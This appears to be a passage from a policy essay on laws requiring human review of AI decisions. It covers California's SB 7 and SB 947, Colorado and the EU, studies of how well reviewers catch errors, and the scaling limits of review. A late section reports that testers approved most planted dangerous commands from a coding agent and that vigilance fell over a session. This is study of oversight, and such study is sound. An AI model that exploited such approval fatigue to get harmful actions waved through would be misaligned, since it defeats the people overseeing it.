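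Supporters of SB 7 replied that decisions made without review were already harming people. In EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a coalition of unions and civil-society groups described Amazon Flex delivery drivers who lost their work because of traffic jams, road work or locked apartment complexes. Nurses who found work through apps reported that the companies had deactivated them for missing shifts when they were ill or their cars had broken down. A reviewer who asked the driver or nurse for an explanation could have caught many of these mistakes.

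The coalition also cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI tools for decisions about employees, and said that 20% of managers let the software make the final decision with no human input. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reproduces a 2026 passage in which supporters cited the survey again, but said that the 20% referred to managers who used AI, which would be about 12% of all the managers surveyed. The problem may still be large, but most managers in the survey apparently kept some role in the decision.

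### Lost adoption and foreign competition

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect use rules to deter adoption in two ways. Under HB 1709, business users would have had to answer technical questions about their AI systems that even expert researchers might struggle with, so some would have decided against adopting AI. Others would have adopted it but left decisions about its use to senior management, giving ordinary employees less freedom to experiment. Such experiments are often how people discover what a general-purpose technology is good for.

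Industry also argues more generally that a rule on how to use a technology writes today's assumptions into law. Mandatory review is based on the assumption that a person improves the decision. If software later becomes much more accurate than reviewers at some task, the law will still require the reviewer until legislators change it. This seems to justify reconsidering such laws every few years, but not leaving dismissed workers without review now.

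Companies may also stop selling a product if they can't tell what the law requires. NetChoice (2025), an internet trade association, argued this about AB 1064, a California bill on AI products for children. It predicted that companies would withdraw useful education and mental health tools along with harmful ones because the bill defined the harms vaguely. The argument depends on that vagueness. SB 947 is also somewhat vague, since it doesn't define when an employer "primarily" relies on software.

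Stoica, who works in the industry, replies that clear rules based on outcomes can increase adoption by making people trust AI more. A company might be more willing to buy dismissal software if it knows what a court will accept as a proper check. Neither Stoica nor the opponents of these bills give measurements of the effect on adoption, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Foreign competition comes up in most of these debates. Stoica warns that if regulation slows American innovation while other countries advance, leadership will move abroad and AI will be no safer. According to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, CalChamber began a campaign in August 2025 against overregulation that it said could hurt the state's competitiveness. NetChoice told Newsom that SB 7 and AB 1064 were "more of the same" after the vetoed SB 1047, which it said would have undermined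 California's global competitiveness.

But a duty on employers affects competition differently from a duty on developers. SB 1047 would have made large models more expensive to develop. SB 947 requires the same review whether a Californian employer buys its software from San Francisco or Shenzhen, so it gives the foreign developer no advantage in that market. It could still hurt local developers if they depend more on Californian customers than their foreign rivals do, but that risk is much smaller than the one NetChoice described for SB 1047.

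### From SB 7 to SB 947

The legislature passed SB 7 in September 2025, by 45 votes to 17 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate. Unions and civil-society groups asked Newsom to sign it. SHRM (2025), the professional body for human resources managers, joined the groups already mentioned in asking him to veto it and to request "a more measured approach" from the legislature. CalChamber's coalition made the most concrete proposal, which was to require notices only for serious decisions, such as termination or discipline, made with little or no human involvement.

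Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13. In his message, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, he accepted that software could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even harmless tools. He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to an employer's software, because employers might want to reward staff whom customers praise. CalChamber had made both complaints in its letter.

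His third reason was that California's privacy agency was about to introduce its own rules. He wanted the state to assess how well those rules worked before passing more legislation (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, disagreed with the veto but promised a new proposal in 2026 that would keep humans involved "without undue burdens on businesses". CalChamber (2025) thanked the governor and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

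The new bill, SB 947, was from the start narrower than SB 7 in some respects and broader in others. By June 2026 it no longer required notice before an employer used the software, and it allowed customer ratings. But it would have banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make employment decisions, a ban that the Assembly had removed from SB 7 the year before. The business coalition correctly complained that SB 947 undid many of the earlier amendments. Legislators cut the bill further over the summer.

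| | SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | SB 947, June 2026 version | SB 947, signed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the employer uses software | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | No general ban | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | No general ban |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
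| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Exemption for small employers | None | None | None |

Opponents got most of what they had asked for in 2025. The final rule on notices is close to CalChamber's proposal. The rule on customer ratings was almost reversed. Reviewers may now use online customer reviews to corroborate the software's output, so a manager might confirm a low score by rereading the customer complaints it was based on.

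Removing contractors from the law probably hurt workers more than any other change. Some of the most vivid examples in the supporters' letter came from gig workers, including the delivery drivers who lost work because of traffic jams. The law does not cover gig workers who are contractors. The clause on proof still mentions "deactivation", which appears to be left over from earlier versions that covered them.

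Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, three months before businesses had to bring existing systems into line with the privacy agency's rules. Nobody could yet have assessed whether those rules already solved the problem, so he signed without the evidence he had asked for. The Assembly had passed the final bill 53 to 14, a wider margin than SB 7 received, so the cuts may have won over some legislators as well as the governor.

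### Colorado and the European Union

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI act in May 2024, but in his signing statement he expressed reservations about its effect on technology companies and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. Negotiations over a revision failed in a special session in August 2025, and legislators instead postponed the start from February to June 2026. In 2026 they replaced the act.

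The replacement act dropped the broad duties that had made the first act resemble HB 1709, but it kept human review. California's legislators eased the burden on employers by setting a high threshold for coverage, while Colorado's required review only to the extent commercially reasonable. A deployer is therefore more likely to be covered in Colorado than in California, but it has a better argument there for refusing a review.

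Companies in Europe mainly asked for a delay. In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment manufacturer ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter requesting a two-year pause. The pause would cover both the duties on high-risk systems and those on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission at first publicly ruled out a pause, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

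The companies got part of what they wanted when the Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, though by less than two years. The official reason was that standards and national authorities weren't ready, which doesn't imply that the duties are too strict. Workers and loan applicants will still have to wait longer for protection.

The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. Europe thus began regulating development while postponing most of its rules on sensitive uses, roughly the opposite of what Perault recommends. Industry pressure evidently doesn't always shift regulation from development to use. Rules on use can be easier to delay because they depend on standards for many industries and on authorities in every member state.

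### Do supporters of regulating use oppose use rules?

If companies say "regulate use" only to avoid rules on development, we would expect them to oppose rules on use too. NetChoice fits this description fairly well, since it opposed both SB 1047 and SB 7. TechNet opposed AB 1018, SB 7 and the June version of SB 947. The European letter asked for a pause on duties covering both development and use. However, these groups may never have endorsed rules on use, and an organisation can consistently oppose both kinds of rule.

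It is harder to tell whether the people who argued for regulating use have kept to that position. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 947 lists neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Databricks among the registered supporters or opponents. Companies often leave lobbying to their trade associations, so their absence doesn't show that they were neutral, but it does mean that SB 947 gives no direct evidence of Perault or Stoica abandoning their stated views. Perault could also oppose the law without contradicting himself, since he prefers enforcing existing law to adding duties.

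Most of the registered opponents of SB 947 are employers that would have to comply with it. They include restaurants, trucking companies and winegrape growers, along with several counties and associations of school administrators. A rule on AI use moves the burden from a few developers to thousands of organisations like these, which have little reason to support it. That burden may explain much of the opposition better than hypocrisy does.

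The clearest partial exception in the technology industry was the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. It registered as "oppose unless amended", so it might have dropped its opposition if the bill were changed. CalChamber and SHRM had asked for a more targeted or measured bill in 2025 but still opposed the narrower one in June 2026. The June 2026 list of opponents predates the last round of cuts, so it doesn't show who still objected to the version that Newsom signed. Uber and Lyft, two of the few individual companies on the list, had less reason to object to that version because it no longer covered the independent contractors who drive for them.

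## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some mistakes, but they also overrule some correct outputs. In experiments where the software was more accurate than the people, adding human review made results worse on average. Review has worked better where the reviewers were good at the task or had information the software lacked. Proposition (A) therefore depends heavily on who reviews, what they can see and how often the software is wrong.

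### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 policies on human oversight and argues that such policies assume abilities people lack. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and the remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". California's privacy agency applies a similar test to human involvement.

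Green thinks these policies mostly fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency that promises a human check can more easily adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to be watching.

One of his examples comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after facial-recognition software produced a false match. None of the people involved between the match and the arrest prevented it. The AI Act addresses this kind of mistake by requiring two people to confirm a biometric match, although EU or national law can waive the requirement for the police. Even where the requirement applies, a second reviewer looking at the same two photographs may well repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

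Green's point about legitimacy holds if officials and the public overestimate reviewers, even if reviewers are of some use. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know that a human is involved in the decision. That extra trust presumably doesn't depend on whether the human catches mistakes. Experimental results on Green's other claim, about reviewers' ability, vary more than his argument suggests.

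### Experiments on people who check software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

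A review rule adds a person to a decision that software would otherwise have made, so the most useful comparison is between the person and AI together and the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, roughly as a reviewer does. When the AI was better than the people at the task, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When the people were better, the combination outperformed both, and its advantage over the people alone was 0.46 standard deviations.

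In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

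The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and the tasks may not represent how organisations use AI. The experiments are also old for this field. AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so they probably now outperform people on more tasks, and in these experiments human involvement lowered accuracy on tasks where the AI was better.

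In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending, two areas the AI Act treats as high-risk. First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The team used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model took gender and nationality into account, while a "fair" model did not.

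The team then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The team paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals were as likely to follow it as the other group was to follow the fair model. Professionals working alone favoured women. Those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

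The professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. They ignored much of the useful advice but still absorbed some of the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias.

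This result casts doubt on judging reviewers by how often they overrule the software. The records that Colorado's proposed rules would require could help identify a reviewer who approves everything, but one who often overrules the software may just be acting on her own prejudices. The result also raises doubts about the AI Act's duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, since a fairly blunt warning had little visible effect here. However, that warning was about discrimination, and one about over-reliance might work differently. The stakes were also only a few euros, and the professionals could not interview anyone.

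### Where reviewers did better

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because they were doing their real jobs. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the children will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the removal score was 18 or more, a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

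The county later discovered that a glitch had corrupted some of the scores. Database queries were returning zeros for information that should have counted, such as parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed approval to overrule it.

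Nobody had told the workers about the glitch, so they must have relied on other information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this access let them account for information the tool had miscalculated. They also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation based on their experience and information from outside the tool.

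The study suggests that people can notice faulty scores, but it doesn't show that they can notice every kind of fault. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the missing information was available elsewhere. A reviewer would find it much harder to notice that a tool had learned the wrong pattern from accurate data.

A study of bail decisions also supports keeping a person involved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges who had seen an algorithm's recommendations with the algorithm acting alone. Seeing the recommendations made judges agree with them more often, but the algorithm alone still produced a higher proportion of false positives, meaning decisions to require cash bail from people who did not need it.

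### When does review reduce errors?

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why review works in one place and fails in another. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils by changing them. Review removes *e* × *c* of the errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

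*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs. The table shows the results when she reviews 10,000 decisions from systems of different quality.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
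| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. She removes more than a quarter of the worst system's errors but more than triples the best system's, because a better system gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. To remove more errors than she adds, she must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one when the system is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is wrong 1% of the time. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI improves.

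The same arithmetic applies to the hotel reviews and the birds. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. People cut the error rate to 10% for the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. They raised the error rate to 31% for the hotel reviews, so they must have spoiled at least 5% of the correct answers. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a regulator can't tell from a system's accuracy alone whether review will help.

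The formula treats the reviewer's habits as fixed, but they probably change with the system. A reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them and so correct a smaller share. She may also overrule the software less often, and so spoil fewer correct outputs. If she approves everything, the number of errors does not change. By this measure, approving everything wastes money but does less damage than confident, careless overruling.

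### Which outputs does the reviewer see?

The error rate that matters is the rate among the outputs that someone reviews, which can be far higher than the system's overall error rate. Suppose timecard software checks 10,000 employees, 100 of whom have been absent often and without good reason. The software flags 95 of these 100, and it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. Including the 5 people it missed, it has made 104 mistakes, so its vendor can truthfully describe it as 99% accurate even though 99 of its 194 flags are wrong.

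If the reviewer from the table checks only these flags, she will correctly clear about 40 employees whom the software wrongly flagged and wrongly clear about three whom it correctly flagged. Review is worthwhile here, even though the same reviewer would do harm if she checked every result from a 99% accurate system. High accuracy is therefore not enough reason to drop review when the software is used to detect something rare.

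SB 947 directs review to roughly the right cases, because nobody has to review the thousands of employees whom the software left alone. Review on request, as in Colorado, may further raise the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, because people who know a decision was mistaken have more reason to dispute it, though some never will.

### When some errors are worse than others

An error count gives every error the same weight, but a wrongful dismissal usually does more harm than keeping an employee whom the employer could fairly have dismissed. Let *a* be the harm from each error that the reviewer corrects, and *b* the harm from each error that she introduces. Review then reduces total harm if *e* × *c* × *a* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*.

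If the system that is wrong 5% of the time makes 10,000 recommendations to dismiss someone, the reviewer prevents 200 wrongful dismissals but blocks 285 justified ones. Review therefore adds 85 mistakes overall, but it still reduces harm if a wrongful dismissal is at least one and a half times as harmful as a missed justified one.

Under SB 947 the reviewer can stop a dismissal, but she can't use the review to dismiss someone the software never flagged. So the 200 errors she corrects are all wrongful dismissals, and the 285 she introduces are all justified dismissals that she blocks. Legislators who care mainly about protecting workers can reasonably accept that trade, although employers bear the new errors. Worker protection seems a better defence of the law than the claim that people are more accurate than software.

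The trade is harder to accept when both kinds of error can badly hurt people. A child-welfare worker who wrongly overrules a high score may leave a child in danger, and one who wrongly overrules a low score puts a family through a needless investigation. The same difficulty arises in bail decisions, where *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compared the systems across a range of relative weights for the two kinds of error. The algorithm alone was not the better choice at any weighting in that range.

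Reviewers may also be better at correcting mistakes in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations distorted by human error. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Reviewers with this tendency protect defendants fairly well but do much less for people put at risk by a sentence that is mistakenly short.

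### What makes a reviewer better

The evidence is clearest that reviewers catch more mistakes when they have information independent of the system. The workers in Allegheny County could compare the score with the call and the family's records, but under SB 947 the reviewer may simply reread the timecards. Colorado requires the reviewer to consider the available relevant primary evidence, which is much more likely than SB 947's review to raise the share of errors she corrects.

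Reviewers also need enough time to use that information. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may both increase over-reliance on software.

A reviewer's authority seems to depend partly on what the employer wants. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A manager with full legal power to reject the software's recommendation to dismiss someone may still approve it because she thinks her boss wants the dismissal. Colorado's proposed protection from retaliation would help with this.

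Feedback is promising but hard to provide. The professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. But a lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer rarely learns how a dismissed worker would have done, so feedback is missing for the decisions where people most need protection.

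Practice and explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch a system's mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment by its authors in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after using the algorithm for several rounds and receiving an explanation of how it worked. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that showing people an explanation, or the AI's level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. Vendors who claim that explanations make oversight effective should have to show that theirs work better than the ones in these experiments.

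Giving the reviewer a narrower job may work better. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person chose between the two answers. Only three of the more than 100 experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to the person in advance. Their combined result was positive but far from statistically significant, so the benefit is more a reasonable guess than a finding. An employer could try this approach by having the software count absences and a person check each flagged absence against the leave records. The person would then not have to decide whether to trust the software in general.

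### What review offers besides accuracy

Someone who loses a job or a loan may want a person to listen to her, even if a machine would have made the same decision. Teodorescu and colleagues accept that human oversight doesn't solve every problem, but note that it can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, says the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in automated decisions, including in the SCHUFA case. The article treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with equal treatment and freedom from bias.

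A chance to appeal can serve these aims and also improve accuracy. An Amazon Flex driver delayed by a traffic jam, for example, can give the reviewer the kind of independent evidence that helped in Allegheny County. But an appeal works only if the reviewer can change the decision. If she has to read out the software's reasons and confirm the result, the driver gets some courtesy but little chance of having a mistake corrected.

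Accountability is harder to secure. A named reviewer gives the worker, the employer and the court someone to question about a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability also reduced automation bias, so a reviewer who expects to explain herself may check more carefully. But Green's warning applies to a reviewer with two minutes per case and no access to the personnel file. She will be the obvious person to blame, although the employer set the schedule and the vendor built the tool. She should answer for how she used the time and information she had, and the employer should answer for not giving her enough.

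These benefits can justify review in some cases where it doesn't reduce errors, but they don't justify telling the public that review makes decisions more accurate. If review makes decisions worse, the extra mistakes harm people who would have preferred the right decision to a sympathetic hearing.

### How could anyone test compliance?

An inspector can easily confirm that an employer has appointed a reviewer, but it is much harder to confirm that the reviewer is any good. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements. One is a checklist on which an auditor records, for example, whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system and researchers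 count how many faulty outputs the overseers detect and correct.

The checklist is easy to apply, but a company could pass it with a reviewer who never catches anything. The experiment measures what the law is supposed to achieve. It must record how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns as well as how many errors she corrects, because someone who rejected every output would catch 100% of the errors. A test that measures *c* but not *f* can therefore give a harmful reviewer a perfect score.

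Such tests would need many cases. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers correct to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 90 known errors. To make the test feel like ordinary work, with 5% of the outputs wrong, reviewers must go through about 1,800 cases. A restaurant with six employees can't do that. The developer of its scheduling software might be able to, by recruiting reviewers from many customers, although Langer and colleagues warn that results may not carry over from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test as the software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining tests with checklists, for example by running an experiment only when a checklist gives an unclear answer.

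The tester also has to know which outputs are wrong. An employer can look up protected leave, but it is much harder to establish which applicant would make the better nurse. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias will be difficult to prove in court, because for many decisions nobody can identify the result an unbiased overseer would have reached.

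Laux and Ruschemeier also find a mismatch between the Act and the causes of automation bias. The Act requires developers to enable awareness of the bias, but many of its causes lie with the deployer, who decides how the overseer works and what incentives she has. A developer can put a warning on every screen without changing her working conditions or incentives. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the drafters time to consider this proposal.

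Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. The agency could therefore not rely on an untested reviewer to make a doubtful tool acceptable.

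The proposal suits public agencies better than private employers, because the public doesn't vote on which software a private employer uses. A legislature could still borrow the evidence requirement and make large employers show that their reviewers correct more harm than they cause. This would slow adoption, and some employers would give up the software because they couldn't produce the evidence. That would be a benefit if the software was making many wrongful recommendations that reviewers failed to catch, but workers would be worse off if it was more accurate than the managers who replaced it. A fair test would therefore also have to measure how often managers are wrong when they decide without software.

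## Can human review keep up with the volume of AI work?

Human review can't keep up if every output needs the same attention and the number of outputs grows faster than the number of reviewers. If software produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes six minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight hours without a break. If output doubles and the employer hires nobody, reviewers have only three minutes for each check.

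The employer could instead keep the six-minute check and let the queue grow. Reviewers would finish 10,000 of the 20,000 outputs that arrive each day, so the queue would grow by a day's work every day. After 45 days, a new case would wait 45 days for review. Under a 45-day limit like the one in Colorado's proposed rules, cases that arrived later than that would miss their deadlines, the first about three months after output doubled. Colorado's law and the AI Act both require reviewers to have training and authority, but these would not give them more time to review cases.

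### A company that doubled its output

Software companies are a good place to study this problem because colleagues often check each other's code and the company keeps records of the checks. A developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can inspect before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

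The company's average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

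The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern from reviewers who are short of time, but a reviewer can also read a good change carefully and have no comments.

Review also slowed for the changes that people examined properly. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least about 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

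Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that undid earlier changes (reverts). Developers also did not fix bugs disproportionately often after AI-written changes. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. This does not show that the missing human reviews had achieved very little, because the measures miss undiscovered defects, security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and a steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once the check before merging has become more lenient.

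The result is some evidence against requiring a person to read every code change, since almost a third went unread and nothing obviously broke. It is weaker evidence against requiring review of decisions that are harder to reverse. A company can often undo a bad code change within hours, but a wrongly dismissed employee may lose her home before anyone corrects the mistake.

Volume is probably growing more slowly at most companies. This one had many new projects and no cap on spending for AI coding tools, so He and colleagues describe the effects as an "upper envelope" rather than an industry average. AI may also explain only part of the doubling. In their preferred model, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, neither significant at the 5% level. Reviewers face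 the same load whether AI or something else caused the increase.

### More code than finished software

An increase in pull requests may not produce an equal increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI autocomplete raised the number of *commits*, the batches of changes that developers save as they work, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions meant for users, by 30%.

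Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what it implies:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

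Here *Y* is finished output, *X* is the code that AI helps to produce and *H* is the human effort at the next stage. All three start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. Doubling both code and human effort doubles finished output, but doubling the code alone raises it by only 21%. Without more human effort, even unlimited code raises output by no more than 26%.

The study does not separate review from other human work, so it doesn't show how much more software would ship if review took no time. Weak demand may matter too, since total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces the study covered. But the study suggests that human work limits the gains from AI even where no law requires review.

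The company that He and colleagues studied relaxed this limit by letting changes bypass its reviewers. A mandatory review rule would remove that option for the decisions it covers.

### Agents that keep asking for permission

An agent, which uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, can need approval dozens of times before it finishes. People who use agents a lot are more likely to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time required approval for each action by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

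These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for many users, but only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

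In products that businesses build on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People seem to supervise individual steps less often on complex tasks, even though there is more to check. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, without data on any review elsewhere in the customer's business.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the quality of approvals. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request per session on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more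 requests.

Anthropic had a reason to publish these figures, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her own files might be more alert. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a bad sign for any rule that relies on people reviewing the hundredth request as carefully as the first.

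Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have used the automated check by default. Some other products never offered step-by-step approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, lists six that can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involvement during the task. Users can't easily intervene in five of the 30 until the agent finishes. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them.

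A legal duty to review every action would therefore force some developers to redesign their agents, at least for the uses the law covers. Careful review would also be very expensive. If an agent takes 300 actions and each needs a one-minute check, a reviewer would spend five hours on them, perhaps longer than she would need to do the task herself. If people didn't take the duty seriously, they would record 300 approvals but check very little.

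The laws described earlier mostly avoid this problem because they apply to decisions about people. SB 947 requires one corroboration of a dismissal, however many steps the software took to recommend it. That seems the right approach for agents too. A legislature could require review of the agent's plan, or of the step that affects someone, such as making a payment or rejecting a claim. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, but people evidently think harder about a plan than about each of many small requests.

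### Four ways to reduce the load

An employer that can't afford enough reviewers could review only high-stakes outputs, check a sample, have another AI system screen the outputs first, or limit output to what its reviewers can handle. The table shows these options for the employer whose output rose to 20,000 a day. The shares used in the table, 5% of outputs being high-stakes and 10% being referred to a person by the AI screen, are invented for illustration.

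| Response | Reviewer hours a day | What the employer or the public gives up | Does it satisfy a duty to review each decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for six minutes | 2,000 | The cost of 250 reviewers | Yes |
| Review only high-stakes outputs | 100 | Checks on the other 19,000 | Only if the duty is limited to those outputs |
| Review a random 400 | 40 | Checks on 98% of outputs | No |
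| Let AI screen first | 200 | Errors that the screen misses | No, if nobody examines the outputs it clears |
| Cap output at 10,000 | 1,000 | Half the output | Yes |

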